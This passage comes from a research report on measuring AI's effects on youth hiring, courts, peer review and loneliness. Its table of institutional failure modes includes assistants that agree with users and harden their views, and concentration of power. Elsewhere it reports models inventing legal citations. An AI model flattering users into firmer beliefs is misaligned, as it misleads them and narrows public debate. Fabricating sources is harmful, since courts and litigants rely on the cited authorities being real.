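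The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs at both ends of the exposure ranking, and the drop was at least as large at the exposed end. The insurer that hires nine trainees instead of twelve fits this pattern. The fall in hiring barely affects total employment because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

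Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how, and how much, people used AI in them, based on scores in the Anthropic index. Employment growth among young workers was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automating use (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). Employment growth had no statistically significant association with assisting use or overall use.

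### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing can also stop firms from hiring. Remote work is another possible explanation, because new employees may be harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how much less employment grew among people aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth.

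| Taken into account | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the result, but the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The evidence on remote work is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a study by Lambert and Schindler that used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work explained much more of the apparent effect of AI.

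Education makes the biggest difference. Graduates hold many of the most exposed jobs, and their hiring could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But education may also be part of how AI affects jobs, since language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates of 18 and 9 points as a range. The estimate of 8 points isn't statistically significant.

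Employment trends in exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young people's employment had grown about 13 points more in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but this lead had disappeared by late 2022. If this were only a return to normal, the relative decline would have stopped there, but young people's employment in exposed occupations kept falling relative to the least exposed ones for more than three years.

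The size of the gap may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23.1 and 21.3 points. The gap therefore seems real for young office workers, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to all young Americans in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

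### France and Canada

In France, hiring has also changed more than total employment. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

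The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. A separate article, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell 28%. It adds that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate, which makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate in France too.

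A Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave jobs (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

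In coding-intensive jobs the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but AI may not be the cause. The rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also mentioned American tariffs and large changes in immigration as possible causes. An earlier paper by Mehdi and Frenette found that some of the trends began before AI was widely available.

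The Bank of Canada's findings were closer to the American pattern. Unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but workers in both groups lost or left jobs at about the same rates. However, the bank measured the change since 2019, so some of the change may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

Differences in age groups might explain part of the disagreement. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was greatest among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers often work in shops and restaurants, where language models do little of the work, so AI is an unlikely cause. A 15-to-29 age group combines these teenagers with graduates looking for their first office job, which could hide an effect on the graduates. Statistics Canada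 would have to report separate results for people in their early twenties to settle this.

### Has a task score predicted job losses?

Exposure scores have come closest to being an early sign of disruption. Eloundou and colleagues released theirs in March 2023, before most of the decline in young Americans' employment, and young people's employment fared worse on average in occupations with high scores. But the scores didn't predict the size or timing of the decline, or that it would affect people aged 22 to 25 and largely spare older colleagues in the same occupations. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains, the prominent studies that combine such scores with employment data look for correlations, which is an easier test than forecasting.

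The exposure scores are a weak guide to any single occupation. In the ADP data, young people's employment rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% in the least exposed fifth. An official who issued warnings only for the most exposed fifth would have been wrong about that 30%, and would have missed the roughly 40% of occupations in the least exposed fifth where young people's employment didn't grow.

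The Anthropic index's measure of automating use fits the pattern better, but its data came too late to count as a prediction, because the employment gap was already 15% in July 2025, a few months after the index release that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for their main results. METR's time horizon grew about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while the employment gap widened by only four percentage points in the year to June 2026. No benchmark score or time horizon seems to have correctly predicted how much employment in an occupation would change.

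Firms can also cut hiring before a model can do the work. Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* reports that the accounting firm PwC dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and that its global chairman cited AI as the reason. If managers stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year, employment falls before capability rises, and a test of today's model can't predict the drop. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

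### What a warning threshold would need

A useful threshold would have to specify the outcome, the group and the date in advance. One example would be a prediction that, within two years, firms will hire a fifth fewer claims clerks aged 22 to 25, relative to hiring in similar jobs that AI barely affects. Hiring is a better outcome to measure than total employment because it has changed first in the US and France, and an Irish government report that Gizmodo describes found the same.

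The threshold would also need evidence from outside the test. A model's score should reflect whether an employer would accept the work and how many hours people spend checking and correcting it. Evaluators would then need to know how many firms use AI to automate the task and whether lower costs are bringing in more customers. A developer can measure the score before release but needs firms or statistical agencies to supply the data on adoption and demand.

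Researchers would then have to test the threshold on past data, including periods when hiring fell for other reasons, and count the false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 600 occupations are about to lose a fifth of their entry-level hiring, and that a threshold flags 80% of these but also 10% of the others (these numbers are also invented). It would flag 24 occupations correctly and 57 wrongly, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. That might justify a closer look at all 81 occupations, but it would be a poor basis for starting a retraining programme in each.

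## Measuring strain on institutions

Payroll records show how many people a firm hires, but no comparable record shows how well a court or a town council works. Anyone who claims that AI is eroding institutions therefore has to say what they would measure. Four things seem measurable, at least roughly:

- capacity to process cases, from the number of arrivals, the backlog and the time to a decision
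- reliability of records and expertise, from errors in files and decisions that a higher body overturns
- public trust, from surveys
- responsiveness to citizens, from comparing what people say they want with what officials decide

One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. A court that dismissed cases carelessly would clear its backlog but make more mistakes, and the public might not notice either change.

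### Seven failure modes

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, define sociopolitical risk as a threat to a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. They describe government as a loop in which citizens vote, comment and sue, institutions turn this input into decisions, and the public responds to the results. The paper lists seven ways widespread use of AI could break this loop. The measures in the last column are only suggestions, a few adapted from questions in the paper.

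| Failure mode | How it works | Something to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on fewer ideas | Variety of arguments in articles and speeches |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants adapt to their users and agree with them, which hardens their views | How often people change their minds when shown contrary evidence |
| Congested bureaucracy | People send more submissions than staff can read | Arrivals compared with capacity |
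| Epistemic flood | Making plausible claims costs much less than checking them | Time from a false claim to a widely seen correction |
| Unauditable authority | AI makes decisions that nobody can reconstruct or review | Share of decisions that an appeal body can reconstruct |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy models with values that the developer chose | Share of public bodies that depend on one supplier |
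| Power concentration | States and firms need citizens' work and cooperation less, as in gradual disempowerment | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages |

Better-behaved models wouldn't prevent all of these harms. People could still easily use a perfectly honest model to send a council thousands of letters. Training can even contribute to some of the harms, because when a model learns to give safe, uncontroversial answers, its answers also cover a narrower range of ideas.

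Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven are already visible to some degree, but the evidence is uneven. For belief reinforcement, they cite the debate experiment with GPT-4 but attribute the model's whole advantage over human debaters to personal data, which explained only part of that advantage.

Their account of public comments also applies to the council that gets 6,000 letters about a road. Proof of address would keep out invented residents. But councillors may also have treated a long, careful letter as a sign that the writer cared about the road, and it is no longer a reliable sign once anyone can generate one in seconds. The council could check how misleading the letters have become by asking a random sample of residents about the road and comparing the answers.

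### Damage from inside

Institutions may also suffer when their own staff use AI. Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that this happens in three ways. AI undermines expertise, because people who hand skilled work over to it lose practice and have less to teach their successors. It bypasses deliberation by hiding rules inside software. A patient whose insurer uses AI to reject a claim may learn only that the bill has gone up, and get no explanation to dispute. AI also isolates people, who spend less time working through disagreements with colleagues. The paper cites a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates extra work for whoever receives it, in which 42% of recipients saw the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy.

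Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". The mechanisms are plausible, but this conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. Insurers also rejected claims for obscure reasons before they had AI. Andrew Perlman makes this objection in a reply summarized in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* He suspects that Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with institutions as they ought to be rather than as they are. Hartzog and Silbey do concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time.

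A fairer test would compare similar offices with and without AI. Researchers could count errors and successful appeals in each, and test how well staff do the work without the software. If skills atrophy as Hartzog and Silbey expect, staff who had used AI for several years should do worse without it than staff who never had it.

### How a few more cases can overload an office

Imagine an office that can handle 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the office deals with them one at a time. In the simplest queue model, the long-run average delay, including the time spent on the case itself, is:

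average delay in days = 1 ÷ (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average delay | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | a twentieth of a day | 4 |
| 95 | a fifth of a day | 19 |
| 99 | one day | 99 |
| 105 | no stable average | grows by about 5 a day |

When the office's caseload rises from 80 to 95 a day, the delay becomes four times as long. A further rise to 99 multiplies the delay by five. Above 100, the office never catches up, even if every submission is honest and harmless. The effect of one more submission depends on how busy the office already is, so the total harm is not a simple sum of small contributions.

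Average delay is therefore a poor early warning. When arrivals rise from 80 to 90, the delay only grows from a twentieth of a day to a tenth, which hardly anyone would notice. When arrivals are close to capacity, the queue can also take months to reach its long-run average. An office would get an earlier warning by tracking arrivals as a share of capacity.

Capacity can also fall. If AI-written letters are longer and each case takes 6% more time, the office can handle only about 94 cases a day, which is too few if 95 arrive.

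Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating such overloads with AI agents, for example to find the volume at which a comment system can no longer pick out useful comments. Simulated citizens have the same weaknesses as other simulated populations, but a test of capacity hardly needs them. For instance, a council could give its clerks 6,000 practice letters and count how many they sort correctly before the deadline.

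### Courts

The US federal courts are a good place to look for overload, because they record every case and can't turn people away in large numbers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases involving people without a lawyer had been about 11% for decades but rose to 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in types of case that mainly require a clear written account of the facts, such as civil rights complaints. There was no increase in patent infringement or securities fraud cases.

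They checked for AI use by running 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 from each year, through a detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged only one of the 800 from before AI tools were common. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026, according to the paper and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). With 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could be off by about five percentage points either way.

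Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, reports that average quarterly filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose 54.7% after ChatGPT's release, while all civil filings rose only 2.9%. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports a similar pattern since 2019, with self-represented cases up 62% and represented cases down 3%.

The strain comes mostly from the work each case requires. When people represent themselves, judges have to read their complaints generously and often explain procedure to them. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record each motion, response and order. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The courts' capacity to handle cases may have fallen more than the number of new cases rose.

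Some people now sue over real wrongs that they couldn't afford to take to a lawyer, so more lawsuits aren't necessarily a harm. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% since. Combined with the 54.7% increase in these cases that Cohen-Sasson found, those rates give a rough estimate that 43% more of them now avoid dismissal. But AI may help people write complaints more than it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson used writing style to flag 13.9% of free-form complaints in two large categories as probably AI-written, and judges dismissed 61.1% of those, compared with 53.6% of the others. Both studies are descriptive and can't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

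### Invented citations

The best-known sign of AI in court is the citation of a case that doesn't exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's worldwide database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough for inclusion. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth suggest about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

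The count includes only fakes that a judge noticed and wrote about. The same limit applies to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments. That search found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one case, which a citation check would not have caught, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot turn a mother's interviews into a victim statement meant to make the judge weep.

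The number of invented citations is also a poor measure of how overloaded courts are. Better models invent fewer citations but also make it easier to sue without a lawyer, so the number can fall while courts get busier.

### Peer review and other floods

AI can both add to the work of scientific peer review and do that work. The International Conference on Machine Learning received 12,107 papers in 2025 and 24,371 in 2026, according to figures cited in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026). Each paper needs several expert reviewers, and the number of experts doesn't grow that quickly.

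At ICLR, another large AI conference, the researcher Graham Neubig received suspiciously wordy reviews and offered a reward to anyone who would scan all of the conference's reviews. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that Pangram took up the offer and classified 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector it used, but it also tested the detector on reviews from 2022 and found no human reviews wrongly labelled as fully AI-generated. That test can't show how many AI reviews the detector missed. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found a similar trend with a different detection model, which flagged almost no ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 but 50 of 406 reviews at a journal in 2025.

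A conference might send out its decisions on time even if fewer experts were reading the papers. Measures of capacity would not show this decline, so organisers would also have to check the quality of the reviews.

In the clearest case of outright failure, a small one, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times its usual number, many of them AI-generated. Employers who sort job applications and software projects that sort bug reports face the same problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain how it can arise with public comments but don't count how many are AI-written. In their closest example, which involved no advanced tools, activists sent so many requests for public records after the 2020 US election that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections.

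### Trust surveys and indices of democracy

Surveys can easily measure trust in institutions, but it is hard to tell how much AI affects it. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that polls have shown trust falling year after year. Much of that decline came before ChatGPT. Trust also responds to scandals, prices and wars, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. With yearly surveys of 1,000 people, a change of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

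Even a clear change in survey results would be hard to interpret. People might trust a court less because they have correctly noticed that it makes more mistakes, or because a fake video misled them, in which case the court may be working as well as ever. Trust can also stay high while the quality of decisions falls.

Indices of democracy, such as those from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, rely heavily on experts who rate whole countries once a year. These indices are useful for detecting a coup or a ban on opposition parties, but they would hardly change if a planning office stopped reading its post. Experts who had read a lot about the dangers of AI might also lower their ratings for that reason alone.

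A government's responsiveness to the public is closer to what matters, and researchers can measure it by comparing public preferences in polls with the laws that pass. But laws take years to pass, and organised, wealthy groups had more influence than other people long before AI, so a gap between polls and laws may have other causes. Delays, error rates and successful appeals at particular offices are narrower measures, but they change sooner and their causes are easier to trace.

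### Adaptation and added capacity

AI can also help institutions cope. If software raised the imaginary office's capacity from 100 to 110 cases a day, the delay at 99 arrivals a day would fall from a full day to about an eleventh of a day. When an office is close to its limit, a small change in either capacity or arrivals has a large effect on the delay.

Some conferences already use AI in peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference provided AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. At ICLR in 2025, 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. But 56% of that year's ICLR reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews, so a conference that uses them to speed up reviewing could lose the confidence of its field.

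Courts are adapting too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for checking this, but warns that AI also makes subtler mistakes, such as arguments that hurt the client.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but they doubt that institutions will adapt to AI fast enough, partly because AI may weaken the ones that have to respond. The court evidence suggests that the speed depends on the kind of adaptation. Invented citations declined within a year because software can check them easily, but adding federal judges takes an act of Congress.

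Adaptation can also do damage. When an office uses AI to sort its post, people can go unheard because of the software's errors. Fees and complicated forms reduce the load too, but they mostly keep out people with little money or time. If a council charged £5 a letter, it would probably soon answer its post on time again, which would look like a recovery to anyone measuring only the delay, but it would hear less from its poorest residents.

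## Detecting harm after release

The studies of US courts couldn't separate AI's effect from other causes. To do that, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. Once a product is on sale, they can rarely decide who uses it. Instead, they look for people or places that got it late or not at all, or times when it wasn't available, or they pay people to stop using it.

| Design | What researchers compare | What they have to assume |
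|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | The change in a group that got the AI with the change in a group that didn't | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
| Staggered rollout | Places that already have the product with places still waiting for it | Nothing else changed in each place just as the product arrived |
| Ban or outage | Behaviour without the AI with behaviour elsewhere or at other times | Nothing else changed at that moment, and few people got round the block |
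| Randomised abstention | People who give up AI for pay with people who keep it | Neither the payment nor dropout explains the difference |
| Randomised encouragement | People who get an incentive to use AI with people who don't | The incentive affects the outcome only by changing how many people use AI |
| Panel study | The same people at different times | No other change in their lives affects both their AI use and the outcome |

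The payroll studies of young workers used the logic of the first row, with less exposed occupations as the comparison group.

### An AI tool on a petition site

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the US, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) treats the delay as a natural experiment, which is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people and not others, almost at random.

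Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical petition grew by 60 words in the countries with the tool and by 6 words in Australia. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute only the extra 54 words to the tool, because petitions would apparently have grown by 6 words anyway. This works if petition lengths in all four countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Corpus and colleagues found that the trends were parallel before the launch, which supports this assumption but can't prove that they would have stayed parallel. The number of people writing petitions had not followed parallel trends, so the researchers couldn't use this method to study participation.

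The tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%. Independent raters found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive, but the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, though this could easily be due to chance. A test before release that scored the tool's drafts for persuasiveness would have predicted a benefit that never appeared. The petitions may have done no better because readers suspected AI use, or because writers who put in less effort also did less to promote them. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

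### Bans and outages

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Researchers used the block to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, but got three different results.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a draft from later that month, reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days without ChatGPT. That figure referred to software releases, which only 2.4% of the developers made on a typical day, and broader measures of output showed no significant change. The draft's replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something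 in those two days, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work such as debugging. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%.

The papers used different measures of output, comparison countries and periods, any of which could explain the disagreement. A longer period gives real effects time to appear, but also leaves more time for unrelated events. Only Italy had the ban, so even with data on 88,022 developers, researchers can't rule out that something else happened there that month. The ban also removed just one tool. Developers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, and Italians searched more for software to get round the block.

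*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) avoided some of these problems by comparing Italian firms with one another. During the ban, firms with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse on the stock market than firms with low exposure. That seems large for a short ban on one chatbot, so other differences between the firms may explain part of it.

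Outages allow a similar comparison over a few hours. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compares share trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading in the same shares at the same times on the previous five trading days. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during outages, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This comparison would mislead if busy news days both overloaded ChatGPT and changed how people traded. It can show that people depend on a tool, but outages end too soon to reveal slow effects such as lost skills.

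### Facebook as a precedent

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 US colleges with a large survey of student health. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a two percentage point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

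More selective colleges tended to get Facebook earlier, so the order was not random. The method removes any constant difference between colleges, and one version also allows for differences that grow or shrink at a steady rate. The result would be wrong only if something else that harmed students arrived at many colleges at about the same time as Facebook.

The paper appeared 16 years after the rollout ended. The site it studied had no feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, so the result may not apply to later versions of Facebook. Equally good evidence about a chatbot could come long after the developer has replaced that chatbot.

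Experiments can be faster. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US presidential election, and paid the rest to do so for one week. Giving the comparison group a short break made the two groups' experiences more alike and gave both groups a reason to stay in the study.

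Deactivation had effects close to zero on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate. It did reduce political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics. People without Facebook also knew less about recent news, but they may have believed less misinformation. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of 1.16 points of the two-party vote, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

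An effect "close to zero" could still matter. On turnout, the experiment ruled out only effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than 1 in 500 of the 10.6 million people Facebook invited ended up in the main sample.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to AI. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, not for company.

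The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person, and the difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. About 8% of their written comments mentioned asking other people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The amount they worked, their mood and their general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

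Chatbots may replace some contact between people, and this harm would be very hard to find in chat logs because the conversations themselves can be entirely harmless. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe instead of calling a parent, and the only harm would be that the two didn't talk.

The evidence is still fragile. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to leave, the study would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have led some to make more effort to see friends.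 The sample size was chosen to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect the study found. When a study has limited power to detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known trial of chatbots and well-being, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned people to use AI rather than give it up. It asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

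On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, however, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so these results don't show that heavy use caused the harm. For example, someone who breaks up with a partner halfway through the month may become lonelier and chat more because of the breakup.

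The comparison between voice and text is stronger because it was randomised. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who used text. But voice also made people talk longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Holding time constant therefore leaves out one way voice might affect people.

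The trial also lost many participants. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,539 people joined and only 981 finished.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had some participants chat with Replika, a companion app, for 21 days while a control group played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or social health, but with only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small one.

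Panel studies can follow people for longer because participants don't have to change their behaviour. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The analysis adjusts statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but it can't rule out that some other change in people's lives caused both the chatbot use and the decline.

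### How many people a study needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as support for a candidate, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here *p* is the share who say yes and *d* is the difference the study should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If half the people say yes, the formula becomes 3.92 ÷ *d*².

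| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | about 4,400 |
| 1 percentage point | about 39,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 3.9 million |

Asking the same people before and after reduces these numbers. If their two answers correlate at 0.9, the last figure falls to about 750,000, still far more than any of these experiments recruited.

Encouragement designs need larger samples because many people ignore the encouragement. Suppose researchers offer a random half of participants a free AI subscription, and the offer raises the share who use AI from 20% to 40%. If using AI shifts a person's support by three points, the two halves will differ by only 0.6 points, because the offer changed the behaviour of only one person in five. Detecting a 0.6-point difference takes about 109,000 people per group, compared with about 4,400 for a three-point difference.

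A simple comparison would need almost 1,600 people per group to detect the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, which was 0.10 standard deviations. They needed fewer people partly because they surveyed each person several times.

A developer with a billion users could easily put four million of them in each group. But its logs don't record how people vote or whether they are lonely, so it would still have to survey users or link their accounts to other records, as Allcott and colleagues did with voter files.

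### When almost everyone uses AI

Most of these designs need people who don't use the AI, and Zhao and colleagues warn that there are fewer such people every year. Those who remain may be older or more distrustful of technology than users are, which would make them a poor comparison group. Researchers can still pay users to stop, but this measures the effect of giving up the AI. Someone who has relied on AI for years may write worse without it than if they had never used it.

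Non-users don't escape AI's effects either. They read text that AI wrote and compete with people who use it. These spillovers can bias a comparison in both directions, as two invented examples show:

- AI makes users three points more distrustful of the news, and they pass on enough of this to make non-users two points more distrustful. A comparison of the groups finds an effect of one point, although everyone's distrust has risen by at least two.
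- Half of all job applicants use AI to write their letters. Their success rate rises from 20% to 25%, and everyone else's falls from 20% to 15% because the number of jobs hasn't changed. The comparison finds a benefit of ten points, although applicants as a whole have gained nothing.

The same problem affects research on language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) estimates how much ChatGPT changed how often people say the words it overuses, by comparing them with words that had followed similar trends before its release. This method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, but it may have changed the whole language. The researchers therefore used only comparison words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and excluded close synonyms of the words it overuses.

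An experiment on individuals can also miss effects that appear only when a whole community changes. When one person gives up AI for two weeks, their friends and colleagues still ask chatbots for help. If everyone gave it up, each person would both make and receive more requests for help, so the effect on loneliness might be larger. Allcott and colleagues similarly warn that removing Facebook altogether could change what news outlets cover. Facebook's college rollout captured more of these effects because it reached whole campuses, including students who didn't join but whose friends did.

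Researchers could imitate that rollout by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen schools or towns. This requires more participants than randomly choosing individuals, because people in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. In an invented example with 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours' answers, detecting a three-point difference would take about 48,000 people in each group instead of 4,400. Developers would also have to agree to delay the product in some places.

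### Who can see the data

Developers have the most detailed records of how people use AI, but the conversations are private. Phang and colleagues, at OpenAI and MIT, handled this much as the study of disempowerment on Claude did. They used a language model to label more than three million ChatGPT conversations, for example by whether the user seemed lonely or the chatbot used a pet name, and kept only the labels.

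Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, but a small number showed some signs in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group. OpenAI can't tell from the logs whether ChatGPT made these people more dependent or a change in their lives did, and it lacked basic information about users, such as their gender. OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so outsiders can apply them to other conversations, but they can't check the original results without the logs.

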